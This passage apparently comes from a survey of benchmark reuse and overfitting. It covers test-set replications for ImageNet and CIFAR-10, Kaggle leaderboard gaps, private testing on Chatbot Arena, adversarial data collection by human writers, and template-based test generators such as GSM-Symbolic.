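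Recent models of strategic developers mostly come from game theory and economics. In *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English language models, each developer chooses how much benchmark data to include in training. The benefit depends on how far a developer exceeds the average, while the drawbacks include weaker general abilities and the risk of detection. Depending on the parameters, the only equilibrium is either no contamination or the same positive level for everyone. In the second case, no developer gains an advantage, but all of them face the drawbacks.

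*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) considers a single developer who chooses which of a benchmark's datasets to train on and how hard to push the score on each, while all other models stay the same. Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether a benchmark still ranks models by their underlying quality when all developers train for it strategically. Raman and colleagues consider Chen and colleagues' paper the closest to their own theory.

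Developers can also try to influence the test itself. In the model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), firms spend effort on shifting a benchmark's weights towards their own strengths, so the test reacts to their lobbying as well as to their models' errors. Their incentive to lobby grows with the stakes attached to the scores and with how easily they can influence the design.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates several of these reactions together, with six developers, an evaluator, funders, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of users. Over 40 rounds, developers learn from their scores which capabilities each benchmark rewards and adjust their investment, while funders give more money to high scorers. Keeping benchmark items and weights private reduced the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks, but increased it on a few.

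Dave and colleagues use the simulation to generate hypotheses, and they acknowledge that their assumptions partly determine the gap. They assume, for example, that the published score is the highest of all noisy measurements so far. Even if a developer's capabilities never changed, its score on a benchmark measured in all 40 rounds would end up about 2.2 standard errors too high on average. Part of the gap could therefore arise without strategic behaviour.

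## Records of heavily reused benchmarks

Proofs and simulations don't show how much damage ordinary reuse has done. Several groups have measured it by scoring existing models on test items that weren't used to develop them. They found far less overfitting than the majority-vote attack would cause, although their comparisons can't always separate overfitting from other causes of score differences.

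### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks on which researchers had tuned models for almost ten years. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from and followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they drew 10,000 images of about the same age as the originals from Flickr and paid online workers to check whether each one showed the intended object. They then scored published models on the old and new images.

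Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On average, each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 additional points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. An earlier study by the same group, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had found drops of 4 to 10 points for a broad range of models.

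Recht and colleagues divide each drop into three parts: overfitting to the old test set, a difference between the old and new populations, and sampling error in the new set. Sampling error is only about one point. To separate the other two, they argue that there was more opportunity to adapt later models to the old test set, so overfitting should have made those models' drops larger, but their drops were smaller.

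This argument needs correcting because scores bunch together near 100% accuracy and any harder test spreads them out again, so a slope above 1 could hide some overfitting. Recht and colleagues suggest a model that allows for this, in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and accuracy follows the normal curve. Under this model, a test that is harder by a fixed amount moves every classifier down the curve by the same number of standard deviations. The last column of the table applies this conversion to some of their published scores.

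| Benchmark and model | Old test set | New test set | Drop in points | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, VGG network | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 0.35 |
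| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

On CIFAR-10, the converted drop is the same for the weakest and the strongest model, so there is no sign that overfitting grew over the years. On ImageNet, the converted drop is slightly larger for the best model than for AlexNet. With AlexNet's converted drop, the best model would have scored about 73.7% on the new images instead of 72.2%. Growing overfitting could explain the 1.5-point difference, but so could sampling error or a poor fit of the normal curve.

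Recht and colleagues acknowledge that neither comparison would reveal overfitting that lowered every model's new score equally. They attribute the drop mainly to harder images, and support this with two more ImageNet test sets drawn from the same pool of candidates. When they chose the images that the most workers had recognised as the intended object, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test set. It was 3.2 points lower with a looser criterion, and 11.8 points lower when they matched the old test set's recognition rates.

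The last result is puzzling, because images that workers recognise equally often should be about equally hard. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the discrepancy to noise in the recognition rates. Only about ten workers judged each image, so some hard images looked easy by chance, and matching on the noisy rates let too many of them into the new test set. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained. That remainder could include the effects of overfitting and of image differences that recognition rates don't capture.

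In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues found that human accuracy on the 590 classes of objects was 4% above the best model's on the old images and 11% above it on the new ones. The gap would widen in this way if models were sensitive to small changes in image selection, but it would also widen if they had all overfitted to the old images.

### Public and final scores on Kaggle

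Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because they score submissions on public and private parts of the same test set. When the split is random, both parts come from the same population, so a systematic gap between the two sets of scores suggests overfitting.

Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, 34 of them scored by accuracy. In most of these 34, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within 2 points of zero, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five had larger gaps. In one, the organizers had not divided the items randomly. Another used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other three had 100 to 210 private items.

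The best submissions should show the most overfitting, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked separately at the top 10% by public score. The table lists the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions. For comparison, it also gives the gap that one analyst could have produced by using all the submissions for the majority-vote attack, if the labels had been coin tosses.

| Competition | Submissions | Public items | Gap from majority vote | Observed among the top 10% |
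|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 12 points | close to zero |
| Allstate purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 20 points | public about 1 point too high |
| TensorFlow speech | 24,263 | 3,171 | 49 points | public about 1 point too low |
| Cdiscount images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 3 points | close to zero |

The comparison exaggerates the danger, because many teams shared these submissions and some tasks had more than two classes. Still, it shows that large test sets alone don't explain the small gaps. The first row is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives only 696 public items for that competition, although the narrow confidence intervals in its plots fit the larger number better.

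In a stricter test, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the items would produce a gap as large as the observed one. In most of the four competitions, large gaps were more common than chance predicts. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. Adaptation to the public scores would produce this pattern. But with hundreds of thousands of items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and the calculation treats related submissions as independent.

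Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum against adaptive overfitting. This is a rule of thumb based on past contestants, not a guarantee. With 10,000 random binary labels, a majority vote can still gain 10 points using 1,000 queries.

*MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, ranks the agents by private scores because public scores are sometimes overfitted. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots the competitions with the largest average discrepancies between the public and private leaderboards, but these discrepancies can come from small or poorly divided test sets as well as from overfitting.

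Outside Kaggle, *MS MARCO* (2021) examined a leaderboard of systems that rank search results. The system that led on 5,793 public queries had an expected rank of third or fourth on 45 private queries, depending on the measure. With so few private queries, the drop in rank could be due to chance.

### Four explanations for mild overfitting

Blum and Hardt suggest that people respond only to clear improvements, which is one possible reason for these results. Other researchers have proposed four other reasons, and the evidence for them varies.

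**Similar models make similar errors.** When two models answer the same items correctly, chance affects their scores in the same way. Their scores differ only because of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose an analyst tests 100 models on 1,000 items and picks the highest scorer, and every model's true accuracy is 80%. If the models' errors are independent, the chosen model's score is about 3.2 points too high on average. If each pair of models is both right or both wrong on 85% of the items, the excess falls to about 2.2 points.

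In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues measured this agreement for 66 ImageNet models. It averaged 85%, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made independent errors. They then calculated how many models of average accuracy an evaluator could score on 50,000 items with 95% confidence that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. For models fixed in advance, the ordinary union bound allows about 257,000, and accounting for similarity roughly quadruples this number.

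The number rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that all models classify certain easy images correctly and make independent errors on the rest. The data fit this assumption only partly, since 4.7% of the images were misclassified by all 66 models, more than independent errors would produce. Mania and colleagues expect this extra agreement to make the true number even higher.

These figures don't cover adaptive reuse. After seeing only two exact scores on 50,000 items, an analyst could submit any of 2.5 billion models next, depending on those scores. Mania and colleagues prove an adaptive version, but it applies only if a limited set of models resembles every model the analyst might have submitted, which can't be checked from the models actually submitted. They did find high similarity in an adaptive search for network designs on CIFAR-10, where 20 randomly chosen candidates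 agreed on 97.5% of the items, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. However, Kaggle contestants used many kinds of models and still overfitted little, so similarity among image networks can't fully explain why overfitting is low.

**More classes make the attack harder.** Feldman and colleagues proved that with m classes, k queries and n items, no attack can gain more than about √(k/(mn)) while k is small compared with n/m. Their own efficient attack gained less, which suggested that more classes might protect a test set even better than this limit implies. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) then gave efficient attacks that match the limit apart from logarithmic factors. For the same gain, these attacks need about five times as many queries with ten classes as with two, while Feldman and colleagues' attack needs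 25 times as many.

Even this protection disappears if a good model narrows every hard image down to two plausible labels. The Kaggle record also includes competitions with two classes, such as "Dogs vs. Cats". Contestants made 1,225 submissions on its 3,750 public items, enough for a majority vote to gain about 18 points on random labels. Yet the competition is not among the five with large gaps, and the number of classes can't explain why.

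The oldest reply to the pessimistic bounds is that real analysts are not adversaries, but this argument needs a definition of how a real analyst differs from the worst case. Zrnic and Hardt propose one in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019). One of their restrictions is that an analyst can't make arbitrary use of answers from the distant past. Their bounds range from the non-adaptive case to the fully adaptive one, depending on how quickly old answers lose their influence.

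In the majority-vote attack on 1,000 items, an attacker who remembered only the last 50 of 1,000 scores would reach 57% accuracy instead of 79%. But the theorem assumes that old results are forgotten, without measuring how much is forgotten in practice. Research communities keep papers, code and tables of old results, and software can keep a complete log.

**Successful models have short descriptions.** Arora and Zhang (2021) propose counting the bits needed to describe a successful model to a capable expert, instead of the bits in all the scores that led to it. The description may need only a network type, a training method and a few settings. By the description-length formula, a 500-bit description gives a margin of about 5.9 points on 50,000 items, and a 100-bit description gives 2.7. Ten thousand exact scores on the same items would contain up to 156,000 bits, too many for the formula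 to guarantee anything.

It is hard to decide what the expert already knows. Naming a famous network takes only a few bits today, but researchers may have adopted that network because of its scores on the test set in question. The bound holds only if the expert has learned nothing from those scores and the description spells out every later idea. Bertran and colleagues could test the hypothesis more directly with AI agents, because a fresh agent has no memory of an earlier agent's search.

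### Private tests and small validation sets

Reassuring records from before 2020 may not hold for current leaderboards. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers had privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and could then choose which to release. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the best score would be about two standard errors too high.

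Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In their experiments, training on arena data produced relative performance gains of up to 112% on arena-style prompts.

The arena's operators disputed some of the figures. They replied that pre-release testing was open to all developers and a matter of public record, and that votes cast after a model's release correct the selection error. The last point holds if the published score uses only new votes, but if half the votes were cast before the variant was chosen, half the error remains. Selecting for the arena's voters, or training on their prompts, may also produce a real advantage with those voters that does not extend to other users, and new votes from the same arena can't distinguish this from a general improvement.

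In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed stored results from automated searches for good training settings and found clearer evidence of overfitting. They call it overtuning when a search replaces one setting with another that scores better on the validation data but does worse on new data. The effect was usually mild, but in about 10% of cases the search ended with a setting that did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. The risk was greatest with little data. These searches resemble Kaggle's small outlier competitions more than ImageNet, so the two findings don't conflict.

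### What a gap between two scores can contain

A gap between scores on old and new test sets can come from adaptive overfitting, a change in the population, or training on leaked test items. The usual comparisons vary in how well they separate these causes.

| Comparison | Adaptive overfitting | Change in population | Training on leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test set against a newly collected one | included | included | included |
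| Public against private part, divided at random | included | excluded | included only if the leak favours the public part |
| Public against private part, not divided at random | included | included | included if the leak favours one part |

A small gap therefore doesn't always mean the scores are reliable. If contestants find the labels for both parts of a test set online, both scores rise together and the comparison doesn't reveal the leak. A large gap doesn't prove overfitting either, as the ImageNet replication shows.

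The records also leave out most queries. Researchers publish the models that worked, but the number of variants they scored on ImageNet beforehand is unknown. The replications and the Kaggle study cover benchmarks that rank models by a single score. Allouah and Duchi have shown that feedback on several criteria can reveal much more.

Above all, most of the analysts in these records were people working at human speed. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one exception, from a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson in particle-physics data. One team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It finished first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the final one. A plot of its results shows a sharp peak on the public data that is missing on the private data.

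## Experiments with people writing adversarial items

The benchmarks in the previous section kept the same items for years. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups instead paid people to write new items meant to fool the latest model, over repeated rounds. The models in these trials, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are far weaker than current ones, so their scores do not show what models can do today. The trials are still useful as evidence about the procedure.

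### How an item counts as fooling the model

In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues ran three rounds on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

1. A crowdworker receives a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and writes a statement that fits the label.
2. The model predicts a label, and the writer sees the probability it assigns to each option. If the prediction matches the target, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
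3. If the model chooses a different label, two other people check the item. It counts as a verified error if both agree with the writer, or if they disagree and a third person sides with the writer.
4. After each round, the researchers train a new model on the collected items and existing datasets. The test sets contain only verified errors, but the training data also include items that the model got right.

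*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public web platform with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. In question answering, two answers can differ slightly and both be right, so the platform measures how many words the model's answer shares with the writer's and counts the model as fooled if the overlap is too small.

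### Scores by round

In Adversarial NLI, 18.3% of the items in the first round were verified model errors, compared with 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The third round used more varied passages, and its rate on Wikipedia passages alone was 6.9%. However, Nie and colleagues replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa after the first round, so the collected items can't fully explain the largest drop.

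Their results for BERT alone are easier to interpret. The table shows BERT's accuracy as they added each round's items to its training data. Guessing would score 33% on the adversarial test sets.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | MultiNLI (ordinary items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items only | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 86.3% |
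| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 86.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 85.6% |

The first score is zero because the round 1 test set contains only items this model got wrong. Training on each round's items raised BERT's score on that round's test set by more than 12 points, and training on later items did not undo the earlier gains. Accuracy on ordinary items fell by about a point.

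Part of the gain may come from learning the writers' habits. Nie and colleagues used some writers' items only in the test sets. Before BERT had trained on any adversarial items, it scored 19.9% on these writers' items and 19.8% on the three test sets overall. After training on all three rounds, it scored 46.3% on these writers' items and 50.5% overall. They call such differences negligible, but RoBERTa also scored 4 points lower on these writers' items after training, with no gap before.

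On Dynabench, verified errors were 33% to 44% of items, depending on the task. Kiela and colleagues warn that these rates aren't necessarily comparable across tasks. The 33.2% rate for natural language inference also differs from the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues report for their three rounds, and the two figures don't form a trend.

Trained analysts wrote entries for the hate speech task over four rounds. The model's error rate declined over the rounds, and the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. From the second round on, the analysts also made small edits to about half of their entries to reverse the correct label, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from targeting the current model's errors.

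### Twenty rounds with and without a model

Neither project had a comparison group that wrote items under the same conditions but without a model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) included such a group and ran for 20 rounds. The study used only ten paragraphs, mostly from old books, so that a few hundred new items per round could noticeably improve the model. It also simplified the task to deciding whether a paragraph implies a statement.

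Three separate groups of 104 to 121 crowdworkers each wrote 550 statements per round:

- one group wrote without a model;
- one wrote against a fixed model, a RoBERTa trained on existing datasets;
- one started with the same RoBERTa, but the researchers retrained it after every round on everything the group had written so far.

In the two groups with a model, writers earned a bonus for each verified item that fooled it. At least three other people labelled each statement, and the researchers kept it only if all three, or four out of five, agreed.

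The share of items that fooled the fixed model stayed roughly constant over the 20 rounds, while the share that fooled the updated model fell. The fixed model serves as a control, because its steady results make it unlikely that the decline came from writers losing skill or interest.

A drop in the fooling rate shows only that these writers found the model harder to fool. For an independent measure, eight researchers wrote 1,000 test items about the same paragraphs without using a model. Wallace and colleagues removed 21 ambiguous items, and crowdworkers answered 93.2% of the rest correctly. The researchers then trained models on each group's data and compared the models.

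| Test items | Rounds of training data | Model trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by researchers | 1 to 4 | RoBERTa | Data written without a model work best |
| Written by researchers | 20 | RoBERTa | Updated model best (84.4%), then fixed model, then no model |
| Held-out items from all three groups | 20 | RoBERTa | Updated model best |
| Written by researchers | 20 | ALBERT | Updated model 85.8%, fixed model 84.6%, no model 83.1% |
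| HANS and MultiNLI, two existing test sets | 20 | RoBERTa | All three similar, and similar to the starting model |

On the researchers' items, the model trained on the updated-model data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on data written without a model, which implies that the second was about 79% accurate. The differences between the final RoBERTa models are statistically significant, but the significance test accounts only for random variation in the test items. Wallace and colleagues ran each method once, with different writers, so part of the difference could be due to one group writing better items.

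The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, which was not used to collect the data and made about 16% fewer errors. The updated-model data may therefore suit RoBERTa in particular, though they also helped ALBERT.

The statements written against the updated model were longer, more varied and more complex, and they contained fewer shortcuts. A model given only the statement, without the paragraph, correctly predicted 75% of the labels in the data written without a model, but only 70% in the updated-model data. It predicted 69% in the data written against the fixed model, so updating the model doesn't explain this improvement. Each item written against the updated model cost about twice as much as one written without a model, but Wallace and colleagues still consider such items better value.

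### Items from other sources

The gains in the 20-round study apply to new statements about the same ten paragraphs. On HANS and MultiNLI, which use other texts, training on the new data made no clear difference.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, found a more serious problem in a single round of data collection. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions against one of two models, BERT or ELECTRA, or without a model. The 741 workers wrote over 150,000 questions about 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. A question fooled the model if the overlap score between its answer and the writer's was below 40%. Because the assignment was random, differences between the resulting datasets can be attributed to the presence of the model.

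To compare the datasets fairly, Kaushik and colleagues matched the adversarial and ordinary training sets in size and in the number of questions per passage. On adversarial test sets from an earlier project, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher in exact-match accuracy than one trained on ordinary questions. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. For BERT, it was significantly better on nine of the 12, and by more than 10 points on six. One exception was DROP, another adversarially collected dataset.

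Training on a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions usually gave better results than training only on those that had fooled the model. On DuoRC, one of the 12 datasets, BERT answered 20% of questions exactly right after training on those that had fooled the model, 27% after training on the random sample and 32% after training on ordinary questions. Mixing the new questions with the original training data reduced some of the differences.

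Wallace and colleagues hoped that many rounds would overcome this limitation. Their results support this only for items about familiar paragraphs. In the first four of their 20 rounds, ordinary items worked better than adversarial ones, as in the other study.

### Tests built against one model

Adversarial items can also distort comparisons between models, because a test built from one model's errors is harder for that model than for others.

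Adversarial NLI shows a milder form of this effect, even after training. The models in the next table all trained on the same ordinary and adversarial data.

| Test set | Model the writers tried to fool | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | none | 86.0% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| Round 1 | BERT | 57.4% | 67.6% | 73.8% |
| Round 2 | RoBERTa | 48.3% | 50.7% | 48.9% |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 43.5% | 48.3% | 44.4% |

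RoBERTa scores highest on ordinary items and on the test built against BERT. On the tests built against RoBERTa, it scores below XLNet and less than a point above BERT. Greater difficulty alone wouldn't explain why XLNet scores higher than RoBERTa on those tests.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 18 models trained only on ordinary data. On rounds 2 and 3 of the human-written test, RoBERTa scored well below chance, while most other models scored at about chance. They drew no strong conclusion about human-written tests because only two of the models had been the writers' targets.

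They had more evidence on automatic filtering, which removes the items that a chosen model finds easy from an existing test. When they filtered a test with the same model they were evaluating, that model usually dropped several places in the ranking and never rose. Filtering with a strong model also left more items on which human annotators disagreed. On MultiNLI, it lowered every model's score to 45% or less, so a few disputed labels could change the ranking.

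Kiela and colleagues recommend having writers target several different models at once and evaluating new models on all earlier rounds as well as on good static tests. The fourth round of natural language inference on Dynabench used two models with different designs.

### Why progress levelled off

The theorem by Shirali and colleagues that progress can stall relies on assumptions that do not hold in these trials. Real writers find only some of a model's errors, and they choose where to look. In a random sample of 1,130 questions written against BERT, 103 began with "when", compared with 148 in the ordinary data. Because the sample includes questions that BERT answered correctly, writers seem to have avoided a type it handled well. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) likewise predicts that writers will converge on the types of reasoning that the current model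 finds hardest.

People also disagree about labels. In Adversarial NLI, other people failed to confirm 38% of the model's apparent errors in the first round and 51% in the second and third. This fits the theory's prediction that disputed items make up a growing share of apparent errors as models improve. The trials limited this problem by checking items, a step the theoretical model doesn't include. In the 20-round study, these checks removed 30% of the items written without a model and 37% of those written against the updated model.

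Nie and colleagues switched to a stronger model between rounds, whereas the theorem assumes that training quality stays constant. The trials also scored individual models instead of a vote among models. The theory guarantees a gain within the first three rounds, but in the 20-round study adversarial data were worse than ordinary data for the first four. One likely reason is that the theory ignores sampling error, and the group with the updated model produced only about 350 usable items per round.

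Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because scores on held-out items were starting to level off. In the theoretical construction, progress stalls because individual errors have little weight in the mixture. That is probably not the main cause here, since scores levelled off even sooner with data written without a model, when nobody was collecting errors. A simpler explanation for both cases is that the model learned less and less from additional items about the same ten paragraphs. Disputed labels can't explain all the remaining errors, because the best RoBERTa model was still about 9 points below human accuracy.

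Adversarial NLI shows no sign of forgetting over three rounds, but forgetting might take more rounds to appear. Wallace and colleagues released the data and models from their 20-round study, so researchers could test for forgetting there by scoring the last model on items that fooled earlier models.

### Rounds with machine-written items

Language models can now write adversarial items themselves. The guardrail in *RvB* improved over four rounds of model-written attacks, but this doesn't show whether ordinary training examples would have helped as much. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a similar loop in which each round trains the attacking model twice and then the defending model, using about 3,000 machine-written attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), three language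 models reworded statements to change a classifier's prediction and were given its responses to their earlier attempts.

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the 20-round comparison with language models as writers, though one may exist. Using language models would make rounds much cheaper, but someone would still have to check the labels. In the red-teaming loop, a classifier labels each attack as successful or not, so its mistakes can enter the defender's training data.

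## Tests whose items come from a generator

An evaluator can avoid much of the harm of reuse by scoring every submission on new items, but collecting and labeling those items by hand takes work. A *generator* is a program that reduces this work by producing test items from templates, rules or a language model, with a random seed that determines the items. For example, a template for arithmetic questions can be a short story with blanks for the names and numbers, plus a formula for the answer.

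### Two parts of the error

For a given model, let p be its accuracy on the population and G its average accuracy over everything the generator can produce. Then

score − p = (score − G) + (G − p).

The first part is ordinary sampling error. If the evaluator draws a new seed after each submission, the model can't depend on the items in its test, so the margins for models fixed in advance also apply to adaptive queries. With 2,580 new items per query, all 10,000 scores are within 5 points of G with 95% confidence. That takes about 26 million items, but producing them requires computing time rather than data collection.

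The second part doesn't depend on the number of items. Suppose a generator has 50 templates, which together cover 70% of the population's cases. A model that is always right on those cases and right 40% of the time elsewhere scores 100% on any number of generated items, but its accuracy on the population is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 40% = 82%.

An analyst who searches for higher scores will tend to widen this gap. Suppose one change to an imperfect model raises accuracy by 2 points on the covered cases and lowers it by 6 points on the uncovered cases. The score rises by 2 points, but population accuracy falls by 0.4 points. A second change raises accuracy by 10 points on the uncovered cases only, so population accuracy rises by 3 points and the score does not change. The analyst keeps the first change and discards the second, and does so more consistently with larger samples.

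### Templates as the sampled unit

If the evaluator drew the templates at random from a wider set, the second part is also a sampling error. The sample size for that error is 50, the number of templates, because more items from the same template give no information about the templates left out.

Let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on two items from the same template. With m items from each of 50 templates, the precision is that of

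50m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. If the model gets either all or none of a template's items right, ρ is 1 and the effective sample is exactly 50, however large m is. With ρ = 0.5, it approaches 100 but never exceeds it. The table gives approximate 95% margins for a score of 80%.

| Items per template | Total items | Margin if items were independent | Margin with ρ = 0.5 | Margin with ρ = 1 |
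|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 11.1 points | 11.1 points | 11.1 points |
| 10 | 500 | 3.5 points | 8.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1.1 points | 7.9 points | 11.1 points |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.4 points | 7.8 points | 11.1 points |

A similar problem arises when an evaluator asks a model the same question several times. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's (2024) finding that standard errors can more than triple once the calculation accounts for the repeats.

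For an adaptive analyst, the 50 templates act as a reused holdout with n = 50, even if no item ever appears twice. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 19 points for one model fixed in advance, and 10 bits of feedback widen it to 33. In the extreme case where all items from a template share one yes/no answer, chosen by coin toss, the majority-vote attack with 100 random guesses would score about 87% on fresh items from the same templates and 50% on items from new ones.

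All of this holds only if the templates are chosen at random. In the example with 70% coverage, the missing cases could not have been selected, so no margin of error computed from the 50 templates accounts for them. Authors usually write the templates that occur to them, but an evaluator can get closer to random sampling by drawing natural cases at random and turning each one into a template.

### Variants of mathematics tests

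In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 test questions in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They generated 50 versions of each template, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them. Scores on the best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did worse on the new versions than on the original questions, and the researchers suggested that the originals might have leaked into the training data.

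ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* considers the spread between sets unsurprising. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1%, and at that accuracy 50 sets of 100 independent questions would typically span about 17 points. The actual spread may be smaller because every set uses the same 100 templates, so differences in difficulty between templates affect all sets equally. Because the templates are fixed, the spread shows how much a score depends on the seed, but not on the choice of templates.

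The drop in scores from the original questions to the generated ones has held up only partly. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They computed significance by resampling whole templates instead of single questions, and found a significant change for only 8 of the 20, even before correcting for the number of models. The generated questions also contained larger numbers than the originals. After they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

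Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template can't produce the question it came from, because the original involves 62 toys and the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. An estimate in ICLR Blogposts is that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges close to the original values. That is a difference of 4.5 points, compared with the model's overall drop of 5.9. The estimate comes from a regression and covers only one template, but it shows that G can differ from p even on cases the templates are supposed to cover.

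Other tests have found larger drops. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava et al., 2024) rewrote part of the MATH benchmark as programs that produce new versions of each problem. Models that did well on the fixed problems lost between 58% and 80% of their accuracy on the new versions, though the researchers expect smaller losses with better prompting. *VAR-MATH* (2025) turned competition problems into templates and tested models on several versions of each. Several models with 7 billion parameters scored between 36.9% and 78.6% on the original AMC23 problems, but between 2.0% and 57.0% on the new test.

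Such drops can have causes other than memorization. If a test counts a problem as solved only when all five versions are right, a model with an 80% chance on each would score 33% without having memorized anything. Having few templates also limits what these tests can establish. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) reports a sharp drop on variants of university competition problems, but it has variants for only 100 of its 522 problems and acknowledges the limited statistical power.

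### Fixed and fresh seeds

A generator with a fixed seed produces an ordinary holdout, so all the bounds on reuse apply to it. Overfitting is worst when a model trains on the fixed items. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels come from a generator. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 fixed levels of each game and tested them on unseen ones. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

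In a second experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but tests on random sequences of levels showed that they had learned almost nothing general. The number of training levels an agent needs depends on how varied the generator is. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) found 1,000 levels sufficient in MiniGrid, a simpler set of tasks. Both experiments measure only the first part of the error, because the unseen levels come from the same generator as the training levels.

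Fresh seeds remove that part but make comparisons noisier. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate and each answers a different set of 1,000 items. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If both answer the same 1,000 items and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the items, the standard deviation is 1.0 points. An evaluator can keep the items fresh and reduce the noise by drawing one new seed after all entries for a round are in. In a search that submits one model at a time, the evaluator can score the current best model again on each challenger's items.

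The analyst must not be able to predict the seed, because anyone who knows it and has a copy of the generator can produce the test in advance. Rotating among a few seeds is also risky, because a submitted program may recognize a fixed set of test configurations.

### Training against a generator

If the generator is public, developers can train on as many items as they like. G may then rise much faster than p, though the score remains as good an estimate of G as before. Many developers now use generators mainly as training material. *TRON* (2026) does so for visual reasoning and lists several earlier collections for text.

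Whether such training helps beyond the generator is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from studies that hold out harder items or whole generators. The three studies below trained fairly small language models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers.

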